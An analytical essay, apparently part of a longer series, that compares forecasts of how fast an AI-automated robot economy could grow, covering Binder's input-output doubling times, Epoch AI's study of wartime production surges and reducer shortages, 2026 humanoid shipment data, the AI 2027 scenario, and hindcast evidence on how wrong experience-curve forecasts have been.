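Calculating growth from capital avoids having to guess a learning exponent, the choice that moved Forethought's date of divergence by almost six years. Most of the quantities in Binder's model come from existing factories. The exceptions are the costs of robots and computing, the length of delays and the savings rate, and he varies each to see how much it matters.

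The argument also doesn't need new ideas. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) identifies three ways AI could make economic growth about ten times faster: an AI workforce that can grow with the economy and restore increasing returns to scale, the rapid expansion of that workforce, and a burst of output from automating many tasks quickly. Binder's yearly doubling needs only a workforce that the economy can manufacture, so it would hold even with constant returns to scale and no research.

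Because the method holds technology fixed, it can't forecast acceleration. Binder himself expects AI minds to outnumber human ones within a few doublings and to transform production. He calls his result a conservative lower bound, but it is conservative only about technology. It is a cautious estimate of the *maximum* growth rate, and actual growth could be slower if people consumed more, automated less or built the wrong mix of industries.

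Binder has partly relaxed the assumption by letting production methods change, but he uses only technology that exists or once existed. Companies designed today's methods around expensive workers and low interest rates. Automated firms wouldn't need offices, payroll departments or vehicle cabs, and removing these alone brings the doubling time to between nine and ten months at emergency utilisation with short delays. Automated firms could also use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and Binder's interview with Forethought covered the case for such disposable infrastructure. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment if the economy will be vastly larger long before it wears out. With all these changes, his central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months, though he considers several of the components uncertain.

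Binder calculated the free-labour growth rate from older American tables, going back to 1947, and found that it has more than halved since then, even though seventy years of production experience made American industry far more productive per worker. Manufacturers spent those decades replacing workers with machinery. That lowered costs when workers were expensive, but it also increased the capital needed for each unit of output, and a robot economy grows more slowly the more capital it needs. A historical learning rate that includes labour savings could therefore overstate how much future experience would speed up growth.

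### Objections and Binder's replies

**Some tasks may resist automation.** Binder replies that people freed from the automated tasks could do the rest. If humans still had to perform one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and by then someone would probably have automated the last tasks too. Moving workers to the remaining tasks is plausible if the work is ordinary. The argument is weaker if the work needs rare skills, since a displaced driver can't quickly become a specialist in chip-making equipment. The claim that the last tasks would be automated in time is a forecast of technical progress, which the rest of the calculation avoids. Even so, a 20-fold expansion is more than four doublings, enough to transform the economy before a shortage of workers limited growth.

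If minerals run short, even large increases in the cost of mining would have little effect on growth, because mining is only about 1% of output. Binder estimates that the first several doublings would make copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining two to three times as capital-intensive, and iron mining about 1.5 times. Together these increases would reduce annual growth by about two percentage points.

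Copper is the most difficult case. Almost all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock means roughly doubling the total ever mined. In an economy ten times today's size, miners would be working ore with about 0.15% copper, compared with 0.5% now. Below roughly 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains and is locked inside ordinary rock, where extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. This weakens MacAskill and Moorhouse's point that the crust holds vast amounts of copper at low concentrations. Binder relies on substitution instead, since aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses if the parts are made somewhat larger.

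Energy is a larger problem. Building an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would be disastrous for the climate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that switching entirely to nuclear power at projected 2030 costs would lower growth at emergency utilisation from 79% to 50% a year, and that solar power with four hours of battery storage would lower it to 45%. Those rates give doubling times of about 17 and 18 months, before delays. Binder agreed with a reader's objection that four hours of storage is too little for reliable solar power, so the solar growth estimate is probably too high for today's technology.

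**Adoption may be slow.** New technologies often take decades to spread. Binder expects AI workers to spread more like an influx of skilled labour than like cars or railways, because they could fit into existing jobs. He also argues that a delay of a few years is small compared with the uncertainty over when such AI will arrive. That is true, but a few years is as long as the first doubling, so the delay matters when forecasting how soon production will grow after automation becomes possible.

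Binder's stronger argument is that growth could start from a small base. In a simplified model, investors put a fixed share of national output into a separate automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. At 13% of output, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, total production doubles in about five years. At 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve years. Regulation could prevent even that much investment, but Binder thinks a ban would have to cover every country, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than the rest.

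This depends on political choices that production data can't predict. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum about Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder makes the similar criticism that Binder has shown an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. Binder partly concedes this when he writes that economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

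**Prices would shift.** The tables are in dollars, and a dollar's worth of steel in 2017 might be worth much less in a robot economy. Binder answers that he is forecasting physical output, not GDP, and uses dollars only to count tonnes and kilowatt-hours, so a later fall in the price of steel would not change how much steel a machine contains. He expects physical goods to become more expensive at first, as investors compete for machinery and construction workers. His answer is convincing for uniform goods such as steel and electricity, but less so for categories such as machinery, where a dollar can represent very different products and a growing economy might need the ones that are hardest to make.

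Semiconductors raise the same difficulty. A reader of the series suggested that expanding advanced chip production would be the main limit on growth because of its complex supply chain and long lead times. Binder doubted this, since chips would make up a small share of the capital even on pessimistic assumptions. But he acknowledged that he hadn't investigated the question in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden within a larger sector, where industry averages would not reveal a shortage of one essential part.

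## The case for judging by past production surges and supply chains

A forecaster can look for the parts that would run short and ask how fast manufacturers have scaled up comparable goods in past emergencies. Denain and Rivière did both in an April 2026 study for the research group Epoch AI. They suppose that robots become able to do most manual work, which creates almost unlimited demand, and ask how quickly factories run by ordinary people could meet it. They don't need a learning rate because they assume money would no longer limit production.

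### Robot production in 2025

The study covers five kinds of robot:

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual output, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

These doubling times describe the annual output of one product, whereas Forethought's robot doubling time describes the stock of all machines. A small industry can grow quickly by drawing metal, motors and factory space from a large economy that is hardly growing. Humanoid output that doubles every six months therefore doesn't show that industry as a whole could copy itself in six months.

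Denain and Rivière also doubt that the humanoid trend will last. If it did, the world would have about 75 million humanoids in 2031. But going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because they can't yet do much useful work. Denain and Rivière trust the figures for quadrupeds more. Customers use these four-legged robots for inspection, security and surveillance. Robotic arms are the most mature product. Factories already made them in large numbers in the 1990s, and output has grown slowly since, although China's industrial expansion set off new growth in the 2010s after a long plateau.

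### Six production surges

Denain and Rivière compare production growth before and after demand shocks in six wartime cases to estimate how much a sudden rise in demand would speed up production. A growth factor of 2.8 means that each year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's. The last two columns are calculated from their growth factors.

| Case | Growth factor before | Growth factor after | After ÷ before | Doubling time after |
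|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

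They conclude that a demand shock multiplies the annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. The wartime vehicles and the artillery shells fit this range, but rubber falls above it and drones below it. Multipliers in this range are larger than they sound. A 2.2-fold increase took American fighter output from growing 25% a year to growing 180% a year.

Applying the range to robots gives doubling times of 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones. The arms probably fall outside the 10-to-16-month range, since multiplying their current growth factor by 1.4 gives a doubling time of about 20 months.

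The drone row's growth factor of 1.32 is puzzling because Ukraine's output of first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a video link, grew several-hundredfold between 2022 and 2024. Ukraine made a few thousand in 2022, more than two million in 2024 and four million in 2025, according to *Industrial Scaling*, an online account of the country's drone programme. The row may describe the much larger market for drones of every kind, where the trend is close to 1.32. Ukraine's surge would be the fastest in the table by a wide margin, and it began from about as small a base as humanoids have today. But small workshops could assemble those drones without purpose-built factories, which would be much harder with humanoids.

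All six surges happened in wars, when governments could redirect whole industries. The United States and other countries converted car plants to make military vehicles, and output fell sharply as soon as the orders stopped. Even with massive government funding, the American synthetic rubber industry took four years to build. Denain and Rivière are unsure which way the wartime setting biases the comparison. Private companies can't commandeer factories, but a robot that replaces manual workers could attract far more money than any product in the table.

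### Building the factories

A new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to build. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic if demand is massive and cost doesn't matter. Their main example is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Binder gives 168 days for the same plant, evidently counting to an earlier milestone. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more.

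Western companies could save time by converting car plants. Ford switched its three-million-square-foot Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months, and according to the study, American conversions generally take 6 to 10 months. Tesla is now trying a similar conversion, to make humanoids, at its plant in Fremont, California, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Conversion would save little time in China, where a new building can go up just as fast.

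Denain and Rivière estimate the floor space needed from RoboFab, Agility Robotics' 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory. RoboFab makes 150 to 500 robots a year and has a target of 10,000. They assume it could make 60% of that target, or about 0.09 humanoids per square foot, which is close to a car factory's 0.1 vehicles per square foot. Making 10 million humanoids a year would then take 110 million square feet, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They estimate that 40,000 people could build these plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

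The staffing estimate looks low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and the same ratio across 110 million square feet would mean almost 800,000 workers, although larger plants should need fewer people for their size. RoboFab also makes at most a twelfth of the output the calculation assumes. Even so, construction time seems to be a tighter limit than staffing. The 800,000 workers would be a small part of the world's factory workforce, and most of the jobs don't require advanced skills, so companies could train people while building the plants.

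### The shortage of reducers

A completed factory also needs parts. The study compares the world's current output of each component with the number that one robot requires. Suppliers already make seven billion cameras and tens of billions of bearings a year, far more than robots would use. Other parts would run short sooner:

| Component | Humanoids per year that current supply could support | Quadrupeds per year |
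|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | – |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | – |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 10,000,000 |

A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast with little force, and the reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers. The design in the study uses six planetary reducers in load-bearing joints such as the thighs and four cycloidal ones in joints such as the elbows. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, and the supply of either type limits humanoid output to 500,000 a year.

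That is about 30 times the 2025 output, or five doublings. If output kept doubling every six months, manufacturers would reach the limit in two and a half years. In practice they would reach it earlier, because the calculation assumes humanoid makers can buy the entire world supply, including the reducers that quadrupeds and other machines now use.

More complex hands would lower the limit further. Tesla's current Optimus design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that this level of complexity could triple the number of reducers per robot. If all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, the type that fits best in fingers, current supply would support only about 200,000 humanoids a year. But warehouse work and light manufacturing may not need such hands. The company Physical Intelligence has achieved high-precision work with simple grippers and better software.

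Reducer suppliers can also expand. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, whereas chips need nanometres, and reducers don't have to be made in a clean room. Chinese suppliers are investing heavily, accepting low margins, and working close to the robot makers they sell to. The study treats a doubling of reducer output by 2028 and a quadrupling by 2030 as reasonable minimums, in line with existing plans. It considers a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a demand shock. This second estimate matters most for the final forecast, but it is a judgement about what suppliers could do and rests on much less evidence than the count of current supply.

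Governments could also restrict the supply. Chinese exporters of joints, software and large legged robots will need a licence from the end of December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). An American company that converted a car plant in eight months might still have to wait for joints from China.

### How many robots by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière then suppose the demand shock arrives at the end of 2027. They assume humanoid output will by then have reached about 200,000 a year and be doubling every nine months. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves about two years of full-speed growth. The table gives annual production rates at the end of 2030.

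| Kind of robot | Well within reach | Plausible | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Humanoid output could reach the lowest range without a demand shock. If it kept doubling every nine months, it would grow 16-fold in three years, to 3.2 million. To reach the middle range, output would have to double every six to eight months for the whole three years, despite the slow start.

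The estimate based on past surges alone was higher, at 10 to 30 million humanoids. But that estimate multiplies the growth humanoids would have had anyway by 1.4 to 2.2, so it carries over the unusually fast growth of a young industry. If construction and training determine how fast production can surge, the growth rates that wartime factories reached may be a better guide. Three years at the rates for wartime planes and tanks would raise output from 200,000 to between 1.4 million and 18 million. This is close to the study's range based on factories and reducers and makes the lower figures more credible.

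Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build robots, and they assume that no superintelligent AI directs the expansion. They expect capable robots to speed up construction and parts-making eventually, but only after the first few waves of production. Their numbers support that order. If each robot replaced four workers, as Binder assumes, 10 million robots would do the work of 40 million people, while billions of people do physical work today. So the study offers little evidence about Forethought's later doublings, and is more useful for the first few years, when Forethought's loop would still depend mainly on human labour and existing suppliers.

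### Humanoid output in 2026

Newer figures allow a first check on the humanoid trend. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) also counted about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Of two other market research firms, Omdia counted just over 13,000, as Fortune (2026) reported, and IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000.

Estimates for the first half of 2026 disagree much more. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier (GDN Online, 2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, up almost 300%. IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432% (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). Chinese industry groups gave higher figures for Chinese makers alone. One claimed over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026), and another claimed over 40,000 (廖, *China's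 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). Many of these counts rely on companies' own reports.

Growth rates are therefore meaningful only within a single count. The three research firms' figures for the first half of 2026 imply that output doubled every five to six months over the previous year, which matches the study's trend. Growth may have slowed since. Counterpoint counted just over 16,000 shipments in the third quarter and 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). The third-quarter figure implies a doubling time of about eight months when compared with the average quarter in the first half of the year. To keep doubling every six months, output would have to reach 64,000 in 2026, which would require 26,000 shipments in the last quarter. In August Counterpoint forecast only that the year's total would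 exceed 50,000.

Denain and Rivière expected a slowdown of this size. Third-quarter shipments were already running at 64,000 a year, and doubling about every ten months from there would be enough to reach their figure of 200,000 by the end of 2027.

Market analysts expect a sharper slowdown. Smart Analytics Global forecasts 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, a doubling time of 16 months. But such forecasts have recently been too low. Liao (2026) reports in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* that Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 estimate for China from 28,000 to 50,000.

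None of this growth comes from the kind of demand imagined in the study. More than 60% of the humanoids that Counterpoint Research counted in the first half of the year went to entertainment, data collection and research, against 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Theme parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the third-quarter increase. The founder of UBTech, one of the largest makers, has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people, according to the think tank MERICS. Investment in the industry also fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June to 8.7 billion in October, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported. Makers can evidently quadruple a small output in a year while the robots are still of limited use, but no one has yet tested how suppliers would cope with orders for millions.

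### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) rejects the study's assumption of ordinary management. In its detailed fictional scenario, superintelligent AI systems direct the conversion of existing factories to robot production. Governments waive regulations in special economic zones, investors provide trillions of dollars, and the AI systems instruct human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses.

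The scenario has two endings. In one, developers slow down to make their AI safer, and a leading AI company starts converting car factories in February 2028. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so a tenth of its car factories might make 100,000 robots a month. Projected output reaches a million robots a month by mid-2028. In the other ending, the special economic zones reach a million robots a month at the end of 2028.

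The first step of this calculation, one robot for each car, is reasonable, since Denain and Rivière find almost the same output per square foot for robots and cars. The tenfold increase to a million is harder to follow, because at one robot per car it would take the entire American car industry, and the scenario doesn't explain where the extra capacity comes from. However, the total includes autonomous vehicles and assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids, so existing car factories might supply part of it without much conversion.

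Kokotajlo and colleagues model the speed of the build-up on industrial mobilisation in the Second World War, and guess that superintelligent managers could go about five times faster. At that pace, American fighter and tank output would have doubled every five to seven weeks. Going from 100,000 robots a month in February to a million by mid-year requires a doubling every five or six weeks, even if the converted factories were already at full output in February. These figures are roughly consistent, but they depend on the guess of a fivefold speed-up.

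The evidence for that factor is thin. The scenario cites a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time, though its authors take the remark "with a massive grain of salt". They argue that AI could do still better because it could talk to every worker and supplier at once and track each delivery. This would help with delays caused by poor coordination, but less with those caused by a shortage of parts. If only a quarter of the million robots made each month were humanoids, those humanoids would need six times the current supply of planetary and cycloidal reducers. AI might design robots that use fewer reducers, but suppliers would still have to tool up within months to make whatever replaced them.

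The scenario also assumes that several companies, including Tesla, will have built large fleets of robots by 2027. Tesla and its American rival Figure AI each shipped at most a few hundred humanoid robots in 2025, according to Omdia figures reported in Fortune.

Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that the robot economy as a whole would double in about a year if it had to supply itself, and faster while it can buy materials and equipment from the human economy. They support this by calculating that Tesla's Shanghai plant makes 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons. The comparison leaves out the mines, steelworks and parts suppliers behind the plant, which is the capital that Binder's input-output tables were meant to capture. His estimates are also near a year, but the weight of one assembly plant adds little support to them.

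### A slower estimate

The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects a much longer expansion. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, he and Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, discuss when AI systems and their machines could maintain themselves and keep growing without human labour. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from the first humanoid robot with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired ones. He doesn't think that first robot exists yet. His median estimate for self-sufficient AI is 50 years, while Cotra thinks it more likely than not within 10.

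Lee bases his view on earlier robots. He once visited a university where Starship's sidewalk delivery robots seemed to work well, and wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but the robots were still not common. As far as he could tell, the hardware didn't need a technical breakthrough. He suspects that reliability, repairs, the remaining human labour and thin profit margins slowed their spread.

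His figure of 10 to 20 years is closer to the Epoch AI figures than it first appears. If humanoid output reaches 5 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubles every year, manufacturers would have made 100 million humanoids six or seven years after the demand shock, and a billion after nine or ten. The larger disagreement is over when a robot good enough to cause the shock will exist. Cotra thinks today's humanoids mainly lack the intelligence to use their bodies, so better AI could make them useful fairly soon. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands, and that a robot that has to go back to the factory every week would not be worth buying.

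Lee accepts that a learning curve can predict manufacturing costs once large-scale production has begun. He doubts the durability of humanoids, which the curve doesn't measure. He also said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even unimpressive ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments have risen roughly fourfold in a year, but shipment counts don't show how long the robots last or how often they need repair.

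## How wrong forecasts from experience curves have been

Lee thinks a learning curve can predict manufacturing costs once mass production has begun. Researchers can check this with hindcasts, in which they fit a model to the early years of a product's cost history, forecast the later years and compare the forecast with the actual costs.

Nagy and colleagues made the first large statistical comparison of this kind. They used records of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, each covering 10 to 39 years. For each past year, they fitted six formulas to the earlier data and forecast the later years. Three of the formulas were Wright's, Moore's and Goddard's laws. The others were Wright's law with a one-year lag, a formula combining cumulative and annual output, and one combining cumulative output and time.

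The formula that combined cumulative output and time fitted past data well, but its forecasts had large and erratic errors. This is a sign of overfitting, in which a model with too many adjustable parameters fits the noise in past data. Nagy and colleagues dropped this formula and kept the other five, which produced 37,745 forecast errors in total.

### The typical miss

They measured each error as the difference between the logarithm of the actual cost and the logarithm of the forecast, so a forecast that is twice the true cost counts the same as one that is half of it. The square root of the error's size then grew in roughly a straight line:

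√|error| = a + b·τ

Here τ is the number of years ahead, a is the root error at the start and b is its yearly growth. Across the five formulas, a lay between 0.16 and 0.19 and b between 0.024 and 0.028. The logarithms are base ten, since the paper equates an error of 0.5 with a factor of three. With a = 0.17 and b = 0.025, the typical misses are as follows:

| Years ahead | Root error | Error (base-ten logarithm) | Typical miss |
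|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.195 | 0.04 | 1.1-fold |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.09 | 1.2-fold |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 1.5-fold |
| 15 | 0.545 | 0.30 | 2.0-fold |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 2.8-fold |

If a forecaster predicts that a robot will cost $10,000 in ten years and is off by a typical amount, the robot will actually cost about $15,000 or $6,700. The average error is somewhat larger than the typical error because a few very bad forecasts raise it.

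These results are respectable for such simple formulas, and they suggest that choosing the right formula matters much less than knowing how predictable the product is. Starting from an average error, a 20-year forecast would be off by a factor of about 1.25 with the slowest error growth among the 62 technologies, and by a factor of almost 9 with the fastest. Changing the formula moves the 20-year error only between a factor of about 2.6 and 3.4. Nagy and colleagues estimate that the variation between technologies is roughly ten times the variation between formulas.

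The most predictable products included beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium. Their costs changed slowly, which left less room for forecasting errors. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports the same pattern in a similar dataset. The yearly noise in a product's cost was about 7.6 percentage points higher for every extra ten percentage points of annual improvement. If robots get cheaper as fast as Forethought expects, their costs will probably be among the hardest to forecast.

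### Why the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond tested a version of Moore's law that starts from the latest cost instead of from a trend line. Each year, the logarithm of cost changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shock stays in the cost from then on. If a shortage of materials raises the price this year, the forecast for every later year rises too. The expected squared error is

K²·(τ + τ²/m)

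where K is the size of a typical yearly shock and m is the number of yearly changes the forecaster has observed. The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which pile up. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the average rate of change, a mistake that the forecaster repeats every year. With five yearly changes to learn from, this mistake becomes the larger source of error after five years.

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with time much as their formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. To account for this, they assumed that part of each year's shock carries over into the next, and set the strength of this carry-over to 0.63 to match the errors. When they measured it directly in the cost records, the average was only about 0.25, too low to explain the errors. The model therefore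 did well at predicting how errors grow, but it matches their size partly because the carry-over was chosen to fit them.

Forecasts beyond about 11 years also tended to be slightly too optimistic, but the evidence for this is limited. Only nine of the 53 technologies tested have records long enough for even one 20-year forecast. Many of the hindcasts also overlap. A forecast made in 1980 for 1990 shares most of its data with one made in 1981 for 1991, so the thousands of forecast errors amount to far fewer independent tests.

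### An error formula for Wright's law

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, extended this method to experience curves, using data on 51 products. (Lafond's wartime study is a separate, later paper.) The 2017 study compared each year's change in the logarithm of cost with that year's change in the logarithm of cumulative output. The usual method compares the logarithms themselves, but two quantities that both drift over time can appear related when they aren't. A standard check on the usual method showed signs of this problem for about half of the products.

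The expected squared error in the logarithm of cost is

σ²·(τ + (τ²/m)·r_f²/(σ_x² + r_p²))

with these symbols:

- σ is the typical size of the yearly change in cost that the change in output doesn't explain.
- τ is the number of years ahead.
- m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the learning exponent.
- r_f is the average growth rate of cumulative output over the forecast period.
- r_p is its average growth rate in the past data.
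- σ_x² is the variance of that past growth rate from year to year.

All growth rates are changes in natural logarithms, so a rate of 0.15 means growth of about 16% from one year to the next.

As before, the lone τ represents future shocks. The rest represents uncertainty about the learning exponent. That part grows with the square of future growth in output, and shrinks if past output grew quickly or unevenly, because the forecaster has then seen how cost responds to different amounts of production. If output keeps growing steadily at its old rate, the fraction equals one and the formula becomes the one for Moore's law, which is why it is hard to tell the two laws apart with hindcasts.

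Lafond and colleagues tested the formula against hindcasts of up to 20 years, again using six years of data for each. After they allowed for a carry-over of 0.19 between one year's shock and the next, the growth and distribution of the actual errors were compatible with the formula's predictions. Other ways of estimating the carry-over gave different values, often near 0.4, which suggests that the model leaves something out. The researchers also say they tested only whether the errors are compatible with Wright's law, not whether a false relationship could have produced similar ones.

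### What the formula implies for robots

Suppose past cumulative output grew at a steady rate of 0.15 a year, close to the middle of the 51 products. If robots then double every year, r_f is 0.69, and the exponent's contribution to the squared error is 21 times as large as it would be if growth stayed at 0.15. If robots double every month, r_f is 8.3 and the contribution is about 3,000 times as large.

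Suppose also that the forecaster has 20 yearly changes to work with and that σ is 0.1, slightly higher than for the median product. The table shows how far off a cost forecast would be if it missed by one standard deviation.

| Future growth of cumulative output | Exponent part of squared error, relative to steady growth | Miss after 1 year | Miss after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the past (0.15 a year) | 1 | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
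| Doubling every year | 21 | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Doubling every month | 3,075 | 3.5-fold | – |

The last cell is empty because five years of monthly doubling would multiply output by 10^18, far beyond any physical limit.

Yearly doubling is therefore manageable for a few years, at least if the learning exponent stays constant. Monthly doubling makes the cost uncertain by a factor of 3.5 after only a year, because twelve doublings have occurred. Twelve doublings create the same uncertainty from the exponent whether they take one year or, at the old growth rate, 55 years. But in a boom, they happen too quickly for anyone to collect new data and correct the estimate.

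This uncertainty is large even for solar panels, a well-documented product. Lafond and colleagues used 41 years of data to estimate a learning exponent of 0.38 (a learning rate of 23%). Their figures imply a standard error of about 0.07 for the exponent. Over the 30 doublings in Forethought's carrying-capacity calculation, an exponent of 0.38 would cut costs about 2,700-fold. An exponent one standard error lower or higher would change that to about 700-fold or 11,000-fold. These figures assume that Wright's law holds exactly throughout, and even then there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of a result outside this range.

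Forecasters know much less about humanoid robots. The Epoch AI growth figures cover 2022 to 2025, which gives three yearly changes. Farmer and Lafond's method needs at least four to give a finite expected squared error when the forecaster estimates the noise from the same data. A forecaster can instead use noise and exponent estimates from other products, but then the main uncertainty is whether those products resemble robots.

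The hindcasts also include almost no products whose output grew as fast as it would in a robot boom. The median product of the 51 took more than five years to double its cumulative output. Only laser diodes took less than a year, at about ten months. Humanoid output is already growing faster than that, so even today's growth is outside the range the researchers tested.

### The tests take future output as given

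All the hindcasts of Wright's law have a large advantage over a real forecast. When the researchers used data up to 1980 to predict a cost in 1990, they put the actual cumulative output for 1990 into the formula. They did this to test the relationship between output and cost separately from the ability to predict output. A forecast for robots has to predict output as well.

In Forethought's loop, each of the two errors increases the other. If a forecaster assumes that n, the number of doublings per halving, is 3 when the true value is 3.3, the learning rate is 19% instead of 21%, a difference too small to detect in most cost records. If the forecaster knows that the number of robots will grow 2,300-fold, the true cost is only about a quarter higher than forecast, since robots get 10.4 times cheaper instead of 13.2 times. But if the forecaster has to calculate the number of robots from the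 loop, starting from a one-year doubling time, the forecast for year four is 2,300 times the starting number, more than five times the true figure of about 425 times.

A good record of forecasting cost is weak evidence that anyone can forecast the number of robots. In exploratory work, Farmer and Lafond found that production seemed more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential trend. They extended the trend in solar energy anyway, and it reached 20% of world energy consumption by 2027. An International Energy Agency scenario that assumed rapid growth in renewables had solar panels supplying only 16% of electricity by 2050. Two reasonable methods thus gave forecasts more than two decades apart for the spread of one factory-made product.

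### A solar forecast and what happened

In 2013 Nagy and colleagues also published a forecast for 2020. They applied Moore's law to data for 1977 to 2009 and predicted that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. The range shows the expected error, so it was not meant to contain the true cost with 95% probability.

In *U.S. Solar Photovoltaic System and Energy Storage Cost Benchmark*, Feldman, Ramasamy and colleagues (2021) calculated what solar power cost in the United States in early 2020, not counting the federal tax credit. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Power Generation Costs 2020 Summary* gives a world average for large plants.

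| Electricity from solar panels, 2020 | Cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Forecast for home systems | 6 (range 3–12) |
| US home systems, average sunshine | 13.5 |
| US home systems, strong sunshine | 11.0 |
| US large plants, average sunshine | 4.7 |
| New large plants worldwide | 5.7 |

For American homes with average sunshine, the true cost was 13.5 cents, more than twice the central forecast and just above the range. That figure is in 2018 dollars, and converting it to the dollars of the forecast period would lower it, perhaps enough to bring it inside the range. Either way, the central forecast was clearly too optimistic. It was also well below the US government's 2020 target of 10 cents for home systems. NREL's *Documenting a Decade of Cost Declines for PV Systems* (2021) reports that the industry narrowly missed that target.

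The forecast was much closer for large plants. Nagy and colleagues noted that industrial-scale solar power typically cost about two thirds as much as home solar power, which turns their forecast into 4 cents, with a range of 2 to 8. Both figures for large plants fall inside that range. But by 2020 large plants in the United States cost only about a third as much as home systems. Solar panels became 85% cheaper over the decade, complete large systems 82% and complete home systems only 64%, because the costs of labour, permits, sales and overheads did not fall as fast as the cost of hardware. The full cost of using robots could also fall more slowly than their price if installing them and adapting workplaces to them stay expensive.

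Part of the error probably came from the starting point. Solar costs had risen in the years before 2009, partly because materials had become more expensive, and industry experts at the time expected the rise to be brief. Nagy and colleagues started their forecast from the long-run trend line, which was well below the latest actual cost. Farmer and Lafond's later method avoids this problem by starting from the latest actual cost, and it has done well so far. Their trend, a fall of about 10% a year from $0.82 per watt in 2013, gives about $0.30 per watt for a solar module in 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* puts the actual figure at $0.26, in slightly later dollars.

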